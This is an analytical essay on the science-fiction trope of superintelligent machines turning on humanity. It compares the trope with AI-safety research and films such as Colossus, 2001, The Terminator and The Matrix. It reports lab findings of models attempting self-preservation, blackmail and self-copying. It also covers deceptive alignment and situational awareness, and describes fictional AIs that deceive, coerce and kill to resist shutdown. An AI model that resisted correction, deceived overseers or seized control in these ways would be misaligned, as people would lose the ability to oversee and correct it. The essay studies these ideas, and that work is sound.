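# The idea that superintelligent machines will suddenly turn on humanity, and its roots in science fiction

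## The storyline and the four claims inside it

The idea that a superintelligent machine will suddenly turn on humanity is a standard plot of science fiction, and it now comes up regularly in public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known versions are the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Literary forerunners include Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot". Scientists have also worried about losing control of machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces this concern back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

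In the takeover storyline, people usually build a computer and keep improving it. One day it passes some level of intelligence and wakes up with a will of its own and a desire to rule. It turns on its makers before they understand what has happened, and it wins or nearly wins. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun described the trope as "almost elevated to a natural law of science fiction".

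### Four claims

The plot contains four claims about machines:

1. There is a threshold, a level of capability at which a machine's behaviour or motives change abruptly.
2. Crossing the threshold changes the machine's motives. It did its job before; now it has purposes of its own.
3. The new motive is domination.
4. Takeover follows quickly and succeeds.

Films can present all four claims within a scene or two, so audiences have little reason to separate them, but some can be true while others are false. A machine might suddenly go from useless to brilliant at breaking codes and still break only the codes its owners choose, so it would cross a threshold of ability without changing its motives. A much weaker machine might pick up bad habits from a botched round of training long before it reached any such threshold. A machine with new aims might seek something other than power. A machine that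 did want to rule might fail, or succeed so gradually that nobody could say which year it took over.

People who have thought about these claims accept some and reject others. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) quotes Bengio as doubting that there will ever be a threshold moment, because machine abilities are developing so unevenly, though he still thinks AI could threaten human survival. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts accelerating progress and the arrival of superintelligence but denies that they bring any sharp break. The claim about speed can also be separated from the others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who rejects the whole scenario, gives its most extreme form in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, where people are powerless against the machine "from the instant it is turned on". If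 the change were slower, the machine might still be dangerous, but people would have some time to respond.

### Superintelligence, takeover and misalignment

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term describes only the system's ability, not its goals or whether it feels anything.

An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against its will. Researchers more often write about "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects several rival definitions, some based on human oversight failing and others on an AI actively working against it. The storyline only concerns a machine that works against people, but societies could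 also drift into depending on AI for their important decisions without any rebellion.

Misalignment is much more ordinary than a takeover. It means that a system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. No one had intended such messages, so the chatbot was misaligned, but it did not take control of anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that separate misalignment from a takeover. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving its overseers or carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them that way. And people must have deployed it somewhere with the access and permissions to do harm, for instance in a power grid or a financial system. In the storyline, the machine gains both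 the capabilities and the propensity as it becomes more intelligent, and the screenwriter has usually met the third condition already by putting it in charge of missiles or a spacecraft.

Loss of control does not require misalignment, either. A person could instruct a capable system to escape oversight, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free.

### How developers train a language model

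Most of the evidence about real machines comes from large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A language model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the strengths of the connections between them, known as weights, store what it has learned. In pre-training, developers feed the network text from across the internet. The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, including a screenplay about a murderous computer. In post-training, developers make the model useful by fine-tuning it on examples they have chosen and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Human raters judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks do. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a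 "chain of thought", before they answer, and researchers read these for clues about why a model acted as it did. Developers also connect the model to software tools so that it can act as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer.

Since developers do not write a model's behaviour down as rules, they cannot fully predict it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways a model can acquire an unwanted goal. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Neither failure involves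 a threshold or an awakening. The agent in the coin experiment had looked well behaved until the researchers changed its surroundings, and the agent itself had not changed.

### Malice, ambition and indifference

People tend to use the term "evil AI" for three different kinds of machine. The first hates people and wants to harm them. The second wants to rule, and may let people live as long as they obey. The third has some other goal and doesn't care about people, but its actions happen to conflict with what they need. Suppose all humans surrendered and moved to a remote island. The first machine would come after them, the second would be content with the surrender, and the third would leave them alone until it had a use for the island.

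Eden classes Skynet, the computer network of the *Terminator* films, as malevolent. The stock illustration of indifference is an anthill. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* observes that people do not generally hate ants, but will destroy an anthill if it stands where they want a hydroelectric dam. Eden adds the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without intending to. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and care nothing for people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

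These lines of thought also appear separately in real arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, sorted the pessimists' arguments into chains of steps. Five chains were about minds too alien for humans to understand or predict, four were about a hostile uprising, and two were about networks of AIs developing goals that no designer foresaw. The counts are far too small to show which fear is most common.

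Ambition and indifference are the easiest to confuse, because an indifferent machine may also have reasons to seek power. Critics of the storyline focus on ambition. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) says that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In a video for Big Think, Pinker blamed such dystopias on a confusion of high intelligence with "megalomaniacal goals", a complaint that Zador and LeCun share. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone that people who expect AI to turn on humanity attribute to it the growth-at-all-costs values of startup founders.

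Defenders reply that the serious arguments never depended on megalomania, the desire to dominate for its own sake. Eden found that nearly all the scientific and philosophical accounts reject the robot uprising and attribute the danger to indifference, and that critics often attack film plots instead of these accounts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that nearly any final goal would give a machine a reason to want power as an instrumental goal, meaning a step towards that final goal.

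That reconstruction only partly overlaps with the storyline. It begins with the difficulty of specifying what people want, as King Midas discovered when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Whatever its goal, the machine then has reasons to keep running, gather resources and leave its goal unchanged. Its abilities grow very fast through an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or correct it, it resists. By then it is so much more capable than they are that they cannot regain control.

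So the argument, like the films, includes an abrupt rise in capability and a successful takeover. But the machine's motives don't change, since its goal was wrong from the start, and it doesn't want to dominate for its own sake. Proof that intelligence never leads to megalomania therefore wouldn't refute the argument, though evidence that capability can only grow slowly would weaken both the argument and the storyline.

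Other versions give less weight to the intelligence explosion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers one by Ajeya Cotra that starts from current training methods. In her scenario, a model learns to fake good behaviour so that people will trust and deploy it, and it seizes power later. An onlooker would see the machine turn without warning, as in a film, but its aims would have been the same for some time.

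### Waking up

Films often mark the threshold with a moment of awakening. In *The Terminator*, Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Here "becomes self-aware" covers three changes at once. The machine starts to have experiences, becomes more capable, and acquires a goal. None of these implies the others. A chess program plays better than any human and pursues checkmate, but hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything. A dog very probably has experiences and certainly has goals, but it cannot play chess.

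How dangerous a machine is depends on its capability and goals. The Future of Life Institute points out that it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the driverless car that hits them has an inner life. A machine can also have goals, in the relevant sense, without an inner life. The simplest way to explain a heat-seeking missile's path is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and it is dangerous even though it has no sense of purpose. Even the most pessimistic writers set consciousness aside. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls consciousness "a separate topic" and notes that people asking about it may mean real understanding, self-awareness or subjective experience.

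Some AI models are already self-aware in a thin sense. They can use information about themselves and their circumstances, which researchers call situational awareness. During safety evaluations, for example, OpenAI's o3 model recognised in its chain of thought that it was being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that such behaviour reveals nothing about whether a model has experiences, and that an unconscious system could be dangerous if it acted differently when no one was monitoring it.

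Whether machines could become conscious is disputed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle but correlated in known animals, and leaves open whether the correlation is an accident of evolution. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If Seth is right, a machine could become superintelligent without becoming conscious, but this would not rule out any of the four claims.

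### Which evidence bears on which claim

A film is evidence about the storyline and the people who made it, but not about what machines will do. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to the four claims and to whether fiction shapes what people expect.

| Claim or question | Evidence that bears on it | Main limit of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There is a threshold | Measurements of how abilities and behaviour change as models grow or train longer; theory of the intelligence explosion | The measurements stop at today's systems |
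| Crossing it changes motives | Experiments that alter a model's training and watch its behaviour; theory of how goals form | Researchers infer motives from behaviour |
| The new motive is domination | Theory about which goals an intelligent agent would have; experiments that give a model a chance to gain or keep power | Power as a means can look just like power as an end |
| Takeover is quick and succeeds | Tests of skills such as evading oversight; facts about where people deploy AI | No takeover has happened, so theory carries most of the weight |
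| Fiction shapes expectations | Surveys, interviews, experiments on audiences, documented cases; counts of works, for what audiences could have seen | Surveys alone cannot separate the effect of a film from the taste for it |

The laboratory evidence has grown quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that, in controlled experiments under specific circumstances, researchers have seen behaviours including attempted self-preservation, blackmail and attempts by models to copy themselves out of their developers' control. It calls these behaviours possible early warnings. Such results are evidence about what models are disposed to do, but only weak evidence that a takeover would succeed. They reveal a threshold only if researchers compare weaker models with stronger ones.

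They may also be evidence of fiction's influence, which makes them hard to interpret. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in humans and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stone that models take unethical actions partly because their training data contains stories about rogue AI and they begin to role-play the characters. On that account, a model that resorts to blackmail to avoid shutdown is partly repeating science fiction, and its behaviour is poor evidence that intelligence by itself produces a drive to survive. Mitchell also asked what difference this would make to the people affected. It may make none to them, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to explain the behaviour. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the stories a model trains on and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

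## What the machines do in Colossus, 2001, The Terminator and The Matrix

Four films come up often in arguments about the takeover storyline, and their machines have different goals. Colossus rules the world on the grounds that it was ordered to prevent war. HAL 9000, in *2001*, kills most of a spaceship's crew to protect its mission or itself. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, tries to exterminate people, and the machines of *The Matrix* farm them. None of these plots clearly contains all four claims.

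The films give better evidence about some of these machines than about others. Viewers watch Colossus and HAL at work and hear them explain themselves. Skynet never appears on screen in the first two *Terminator* films, and the war in *The Matrix* ended long before the story begins. In those films, viewers learn about the machines' motives mostly from characters who did not witness the events and may be wrong.

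### Colossus and the order to prevent war

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which Joseph Sargent directed from a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer full control of its nuclear weapons. The computer, Colossus, lies beneath the Rocky Mountains, where nobody can tamper with it. Its designer, Charles Forbin, switches it on at the start of the film. *Colossus*, a scholarly commentary from the University of Southern California, stresses that the handover is irrevocable. People have given the machine the means to take over the world before it has shown any sign of wanting to.

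Almost at once Colossus detects Guardian, a similar Soviet system that American planners knew nothing about, and asks to be connected to it. The scientists agree after taking steps to protect their secrets. The two machines start with simple calculations, progress through advanced calculus, and soon use a language that only they understand. Their mathematics quickly surpasses human knowledge, which is the closest the film comes to a threshold. But Colossus turns on people only later, when the American and Soviet governments cut the connection because they are worried about what the machines may be telling each other.

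According to the synopsis in *The Forbin Project*, from the American film channel TCM, Colossus threatens to retaliate unless the governments restore the line. Each machine prepares to attack the other's country, and the governments give in slightly too late. The machines stop a missile heading for an American base, but another destroys its target in Russia, a town according to TCM and an oil refinery according to Young.

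For the rest of the film, Colossus controls people by threatening to launch more missiles. It needs no robot army, because people obey as long as they believe the threat. Colossus and Guardian order the execution of Dr Kuprin, the Soviet scientist who built Guardian, and Russian agents shoot him. Colossus keeps Forbin under constant watch, but he persuades it to leave him alone four nights a week with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who poses as his mistress and carries messages to his team. When the team tries to overload Colossus, it finds out, has two technicians executed, and blows up missile sites in both countries.

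In its closing broadcast, Colossus introduces itself as "the voice of world control". It offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death", and it promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. "We can coexist, but only on my terms," it says. When it predicts that people will in time regard it with love as well as respect and awe, Forbin answers "Never!" USC's *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek page, lists that prediction as an unreasonable claim.

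Taken alone, the broadcast sounds like a tyrant's speech, and several writers interpret it that way. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that "develops ambitions of its own". The USC commentary refers to "rogue computer megalomania" and traces the drive for power and self-preservation to the machine's sentience. On this reading, Colossus acquires a new desire to dominate.

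Colossus itself says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," a line quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, and adds that it has attained this object. University of Sydney's *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a short review whose one-word verdict is "Logical", accepts this explanation, describing the computer as neither emotional nor psychotic but required by its code to prevent war. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, reasons that because people start wars, a machine that has to prevent war must control people. Colossus justifies its killings in the same way, saying that thousands of deaths now will prevent millions later.

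Whether Colossus changed its goal depends on what the goal was. TCM's synopsis describes a computer programmed to defend the Western world. If that was its goal, Colossus abandoned it when it joined forces with the Soviet machine and blew up an American missile site. But Colossus may have been told to prevent war, in which case it has carried out the order more thoroughly than its makers foresaw.

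The second reading explains more of the plot. It accounts for the two machines' cooperation, because both were built to prevent a war. Had they been built to win one, they would have every reason to distrust each other. The threats, executions and surveillance all serve to prevent war, as does the punishment of saboteurs, since Colossus cannot prevent wars if someone disables it. In the USC commentary, Colossus destroys Guardian after their data banks merge, which would better suit an ambitious machine, but in TCM's and RetroZap's accounts the two become one.

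In the broadcast, Colossus also talks of curing disease, extending itself into new machines devoted to "the wider fields of truth and knowledge", and winning people's love, none of which it was asked to do. These might be further steps towards a lasting peace, or signs that it has come to value ruling for its own sake. No scene shows which is true. To settle the question, Sargent would have had to show what Colossus chose when it could secure peace by giving up power.

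### HAL's breakdown

HAL 9000 controls the spacecraft Discovery One on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. HAL talks, plays chess and monitors the crew. It never has a moment of awakening, and it seems to be as intelligent when viewers first meet it as it ever will be. In an early television interview, it calls itself a "conscious entity". The interviewer asks Bowman about HAL's emotions, and he replies that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully answer whether they are real. Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)*, a study guide to the character, finds plenty of evidence in the film for both answers.

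HAL may even be making mistakes from early on. It beats Poole at chess, but Idyllopus Press' *Stanley Kubrick's Film 2001*, a shot-by-shot commentary, finds that HAL mistakenly announces a move from Poole's side of the board. It is unclear whether the director, Stanley Kubrick, intended this.

The serious trouble starts with a conversation transcribed in Fingerweb's *Dialog-Auszüge aus dem Film "2001"*. HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts and admits it suspects there are odd things about the mission. It mentions rumours of a discovery on the moon, the tight security, and the "melodramatic touch" of putting the three scientists aboard already asleep, after months of separate training. Bowman guesses that HAL is compiling a psychological report on the crew, and HAL agrees. It then says that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, is about to fail.

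Bowman brings the unit in, and tests find nothing wrong with it. An identical HAL 9000 on Earth concludes that the ship's computer has made a mistake, which HAL blames on human error. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting HAL if the unit turns out to work, but HAL reads their lips. When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL kills him. It then switches off the life support of the sleeping scientists and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Poole never finishes the job, so nobody learns whether the unit would have failed. Idyllopus Press observes that the audience has largely forgotten this question by then.

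HAL gives Bowman two reasons for keeping him out of the ship, in dialogue that the University of Illinois reproduces. The first is loyalty to the job: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." The second is that HAL knows about the plan to disconnect it and can't allow that to happen. These may be the same reason if HAL believes the mission will fail without it.

Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock and starts to shut HAL down. HAL admits to "some very poor decisions" and promises that its work will return to normal. Shmoop reads this as a lie from a machine that will try anything to survive, though HAL could equally be sincere. As Bowman works, HAL sinks into a childlike state and recites lines from its first demonstration. Another commentary, the University of Southern California's *2001*, points out how closely this scene mirrors the deaths of the scientists,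 with Bowman now showing the same wordless composure that HAL showed as it watched them die.

Kubrick never explains in the film why HAL does any of this, but he supplies a clue and leaves viewers to decide whether it matters. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals the purpose of the voyage. Eighteen months earlier, people found an alien object on the moon that had sent a single powerful radio signal towards Jupiter. HAL was the only member of the waking crew who knew this, so when it asked Bowman about strange rumours, it was keeping the secret behind them.

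Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and the novel alongside it, made HAL's conflict explicit in the novel. HAL's basic purpose is to report information accurately, but its orders require it to hide the truth from the men it works with. According to LitCharts' *2001*, the deception makes HAL feel guilty, which eventually leads to its false prediction about the AE-35. According to Mind Matters (2026), the report about the unit is a lie, and HAL murders Poole to cover it up. In both versions, officials on Earth created the conflict, and HAL might have worked perfectly well with different orders.

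Kubrick gave Gelmis another explanation in *The Film Director as Superstar*, a book of interviews. He attributed the killings to "an acute emotional crisis" that HAL suffered because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. This fits the pride in its accuracy that Bowman noticed in the television interview. Kubrick also claimed that most advanced computer theorists thought any machine that was more intelligent than people and could learn from experience would inevitably have emotions, including fear, love, hate and envy. Such a machine, he said, could have a nervous breakdown.

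Kubrick believed in a kind of threshold, but HAL had passed it before the story began. He thought a machine that passed it would have the full range of emotion, with no special bias towards ambition.

Neither explanation settles what happens in the film. Kubrick told Gelmis that the novel differed from the film and that Clarke had written it after seeing only parts of the footage. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* finds support for the secrecy explanation in the sequel, *2010*, and in early drafts of the script. But the drafts are a poor guide because Kubrick kept changing them. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* prints part of one in which a second HAL encourages Bowman to go ahead and disconnect the first, calling it "dangerously unreliable". The Register's *2001* (2018) describes this second computer as benevolent and determined to thwart its evil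 twin.

Kubrick cut the friendly HAL but kept a computer on Earth that is identical to the ship's and never harms anyone. If intelligence alone turned machines against people, both computers should have done so. Clarke's explanation accounts for the difference, because only the computer on the ship had to deceive the people around it.

HAL kills four people while trying to finish a mission that humans gave it, but it has no wish to rule anybody. Its judgement about what the mission permits changes in Clarke's account, or its emotional stability in Kubrick's.

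### Two accounts of Skynet

The first *Terminator* film explains Skynet's motives mostly in one short speech, quoted in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells Sarah Connor about defence network computers that people had connected to everything and put in charge of it. "They say it got smart, a new order of intelligence," he says. Reese says it then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond", choosing extermination.

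Reese's brief account of Skynet covers nearly the whole storyline. The machine crosses a threshold and its motives change, so that a system built to fight one enemy now counts its owners as enemies too. It decides before anyone could respond. Only the desire to rule is missing, because Skynet wants people dead. Reese does not mention self-awareness or any attempt to switch Skynet off. He is also repeating hearsay, as "they say" makes clear. He grew up after the war and cannot know what went on inside a military computer in the microsecond before it.

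In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, a Terminator, one of Skynet's humanoid killing machines, gives a better-informed account of the same events. The human resistance has reprogrammed it and sent it back in time to help. It says that the US Congress funds Skynet and that the system goes online on 4 August 1997, removing human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. People panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies in the United States. Filmsite summarises the launch as retaliation for being unplugged.

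The awakening, with its famous time stamp, and the provocation are therefore both additions from 1991. The 1991 Skynet strikes back at people who are trying to end its existence, whereas the one Reese describes condemns humanity unprompted. It has also been running for twenty-five days, so its makers have some warning, even if they waste it. The two speeches can be reconciled by supposing that the attempted shutdown made people look like a threat, but nothing in the first film suggests this.

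A machine with almost any goal might resist being shut down, but self-defence explains less of what Skynet does afterwards. It hunts the survivors for decades, uses some of them as slave labour, and disguises its killers as humans to get them into the survivors' camps. Eden calls Skynet malevolent, which fits these scenes well. But neither speech mentions malice, and a computer that had classed every human as a permanent threat would probably do much the same without feeling any.

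The Terminators show no such independence. In the first film, one of them loads a shotgun in a gun shop. When the owner says it can't do that, it answers "Wrong" and shoots him. In the second film, the same model protects Sarah's young son John, learns about human feelings and becomes a father figure to him. It is no less intelligent than its predecessor, but the resistance has given it a different task. James Cameron, who directed both films, never explains why Skynet acquires purposes nobody gave it when the Terminators' conduct depends on their instructions.

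Later sequels move closer to the takeover storyline. *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) adds deception. Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a virus, the military uses Skynet to remove the infection from its defence systems, and Skynet seizes the machines around it and attacks. Skynet has already turned on its makers when they hand it the weapons, so the handover is a trap. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but Legion, a different system that people built for cyberwarfare, turns on humanity anyway. Because Legion comes from an unrelated project, rebellion looks less like the result of a design fault and more like what such computers do, which is much closer to the "natural law" that Zador and LeCun complain about than anything Reese describes.

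Skynet attacks quickly but doesn't win. The nuclear war kills most of the human population, yet by 2029 the resistance has destroyed Skynet's defence grid, and Skynet sends a Terminator back in time to kill Sarah Connor in a last effort to avoid defeat.

### Who struck first in The Matrix

In *The Matrix*, the rebel leader Morpheus tells the hero, Neo, how the machines came to power, though he has "only bits and pieces of information". He says that some time in the early twenty-first century, humanity celebrated as it "gave birth to AI", "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines". Of the war that followed, he says, "We don't know who struck first, us or them", in the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*. He does know that people darkened the sky, hoping to cut the machines off from the solar power they ran on. The machines turned to human bodies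 for energy instead. They now grow people in vast fields and feed their minds a simulated world, the Matrix, to keep them under control.

In Morpheus's account in The Matrix, the machine is conscious from the start, so there is no obedient system that later becomes conscious and turns on people. The machine may not have betrayed anyone, since for all Morpheus knows, people attacked it when it was new and had done nothing to them.

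The machines in *The Matrix* dominate human beings far more completely than Colossus does, but according to Morpheus they do it to keep the power on. The physics doesn't work, since people must take in more energy as food than they give off as heat, but the motive is clear. Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the simulation, says the machines designed the first Matrix as a perfect world in which no one suffered, but the inhabitants rejected it and "entire crops were lost". Building a paradise fits the motive of a farmer, who might well want contented livestock, better than it fits hatred of people.

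Smith hates people. It calls human beings "a disease, a cancer of this planet" and compares them to a virus that consumes everything and moves on. After sending the other agents out of the room, it says that it can't bear the smell of humans and wants to leave the simulation, which it expects to do once the machines have destroyed Zion, the rebels' last city. When the agents come back, one of them asks what it was doing, so the outburst is better evidence about Smith than about the machines as a whole. Its speech on evolution comes closer to expressing an ambition that the machines share. People had their time, like the dinosaurs, it tells Morpheus, and "the future is our world". A viewer could see the film as an example of a malicious machine, an ambitious one or an indifferent one, depending on which speech made the strongest impression.

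Four years later the Wachowskis, who made *The Matrix*, filled in the film's backstory in *The Animatrix*, a collection of animated shorts that includes Mahiro Maeda's two-part "The Second Renaissance". In the twenty-first century, people build robots as servants, and the robots are content to serve. In 2090 a robot called B1-66ER kills its owner and a mechanic who has come to deactivate it. According to Matrix Wiki, the robot had overheard its owner planning to scrap it. At its trial it testifies that it did not want to die. The court finds it guilty, robots and human sympathisers protest, and governments respond by trying to destroy every robot.

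The surviving machines set up their own country, Zero One, in the desert. It makes better goods than its human rivals and ruins their economies. The United Nations rejects its request to join, and the human nations impose a blockade. Collar recounts in *The Animatrix : Second Renaissance (2003)* that the UN then starts the war by carpet-bombing Zero One with nuclear weapons. The bombs do the machines little damage, and they invade. In desperation, human commanders release a cloud of tiny machines that blackens the sky. The humans still lose, and at the surrender ceremony the machines' envoy sets off a nuclear bomb that kills the remaining human leaders.

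This more or less answers Morpheus's question. People started the war, although a robot had committed the first killing, in what it called self-defence. Fifty-eight years pass between that killing and the bombing of Zero One in 2148. In that time the robots go from servants to refugees to citizens of a rich trading state, and at nearly every step they are reacting to something people have done. Their abilities also grow enormously, but nobody attributes their hostility to that growth. The robots' final bomb is harder to excuse, because they have already won the war by then.

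The backstory is imperfect evidence because it dates the first true AI decades later than Morpheus does and is presented as a file in an archive, so viewers see only a chronicler's version of the war. Another short in the collection, "Matriculated", supports the same reading. Human rebels capture hostile machines and try to win them over by teaching them compassion. The plan would be pointless if intelligence automatically made machines hostile, and it works on at least one of them.

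### The films compared

| Film | Threshold | Change of motive | Domination | Quick and successful takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* (1968) | No | A breakdown, not a new goal | No | No; Bowman disconnects HAL |
| *Colossus* (1970) | Weak; rapid learning with Guardian | Disputed; it may be following its order | Yes, probably as a means to peace | Yes |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes; it "got smart" | Yes | Extermination, not rule | Quick, but people win the war |
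| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Yes, timed to the minute | Yes; it fights to survive | As in the first film | Quick, but the heroes try to prevent it |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | No; AI is conscious from birth | Unknown | Yes, mainly for energy | Successful; speed unknown |
| "The Second Renaissance" (2003) | No | Yes, after mistreatment | Yes, at the end of a war | Successful, but over decades |

The familiar plot, in which a computer wakes up, wants power and strikes before anyone understands what is happening, combines parts of several films, none of which contains all of it. *The Terminator* comes closest, because Reese's speech describes a machine that crosses a threshold, gains a new motive and decides instantly, but that machine doesn't want to rule. Colossus is the clearest example of one that does, though it arguably never changes its goal. The awakening comes from *Terminator 2*, where people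 make the first hostile move.

Specialists combine the films in the same way. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, take the *Terminator* series as the model for most fiction about AI going wrong, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. They treat *Colossus* as a variation in which the AI imprisons humanity to end conflict. They code each story by the harm it involves and how the failure came about. They code *Terminator* as involving physical harm but not *Colossus*, although Colossus kills thousands of people.

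Their coding of the causes is more perceptive. They code both stories identically, attributing each failure to human negligence and to decisions that people made deliberately but without malice, starting with the basic concept of the system. The films support this, because Forbin and the fictional Congress make takeover possible by giving a computer sole control of nuclear weapons. A much less intelligent machine could do terrible damage with the same control.

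Reference works and reviews simplify the films too. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* says the network in the 1984 film developed self-awareness, an explanation that comes from the sequel. Frame Rated's *Colossus* calls the computer megalomaniac, though it adds that the film's issues are far subtler than that. *I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that* (Walsh, 2020) reports that HAL ranks thirteenth on the American Film Institute's list of villains, although HAL's orders may have driven it to a breakdown.

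These recollections come from people who write about films and may not be typical. Comparing scripts can establish that people try to unplug Skynet in the second Terminator film's account but not in the first's. Researchers have to study audiences to learn whether any viewer noticed the difference, or whether either film made anyone more afraid of computers.

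## How the storyline developed in fiction, and its exchange with computer science

Very little in the four films was new. By 1967, novels and magazines had already featured machines that replace humanity, become conscious without warning, hate their makers or take charge of people for their own good. Writers came up with these ideas separately over about a century, most of it before electronic computers existed.

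### Butler's patient machines

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* fits the storyline badly, though it often gets credit for starting the tradition. Victor Frankenstein builds the creature from flesh, and it turns violent because Victor and nearly everyone else it meets reject it. The novel comes closest to a takeover when Victor, while building the creature a mate, begins to fear that "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth" and tears the unfinished body apart.

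Samuel Butler, an Englishman who was farming sheep in New Zealand, is a better starting point. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, Butler obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, and published a dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

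The letter applies Darwin's theory to machines. They improve far faster than plants or animals do, and usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to be for machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Humans would eventually become the inferior race, living with machines much as horses and dogs live with humans. The machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler wrote of the machines that "ambition will never torture them". The letter nevertheless calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

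Butler's takeover is therefore much closer to a society drifting into dependence on machines than to *The Terminator*. It has no single turning point, and the machines neither betray people nor want to rule them.

Butler rewrote the letter in 1865 and later worked it into the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has outlawed advanced machinery. The narrator translates the treatise that led to the ban. Its author argues that consciousness once appeared on a planet that had none, so it could appear again in machines. He finds no reassurance in how little consciousness machines have now, since a mollusc doesn't have much either. He considers even the most advanced existing machines harmless, but he fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they are changing and proposes destroying the advanced ones while people still can. It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this,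 because the novel also includes the opposite argument, that machines are merely extra limbs for the people who use them.

Other writers also told this slow version of the story. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, describes E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people depend on a global machine for everything and civilisation ends when it breaks down. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines take over all human activities and eventually eliminate humanity.

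### The revolt in R.U.R.

Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* already contains almost the whole storyline, though it has no computers. The Robots are living workers made in a factory from a chemical substitute for protoplasm. Employers use them to replace human labour, people arm them against rioting workers, and governments then turn them into soldiers.

Trouble starts with Radius, a Robot to which the scientist Dr Gall has given a better brain than a human's. Radius smashes statues and refuses to work. "I don't want a master," it tells Helena, the factory manager's wife, and then, "I want to be master over people." Soon an international organisation of Robots issues a manifesto that describes humans as parasites and orders Robots everywhere to kill them all and then go back to work. The Robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships. They spare only Alquist,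 a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

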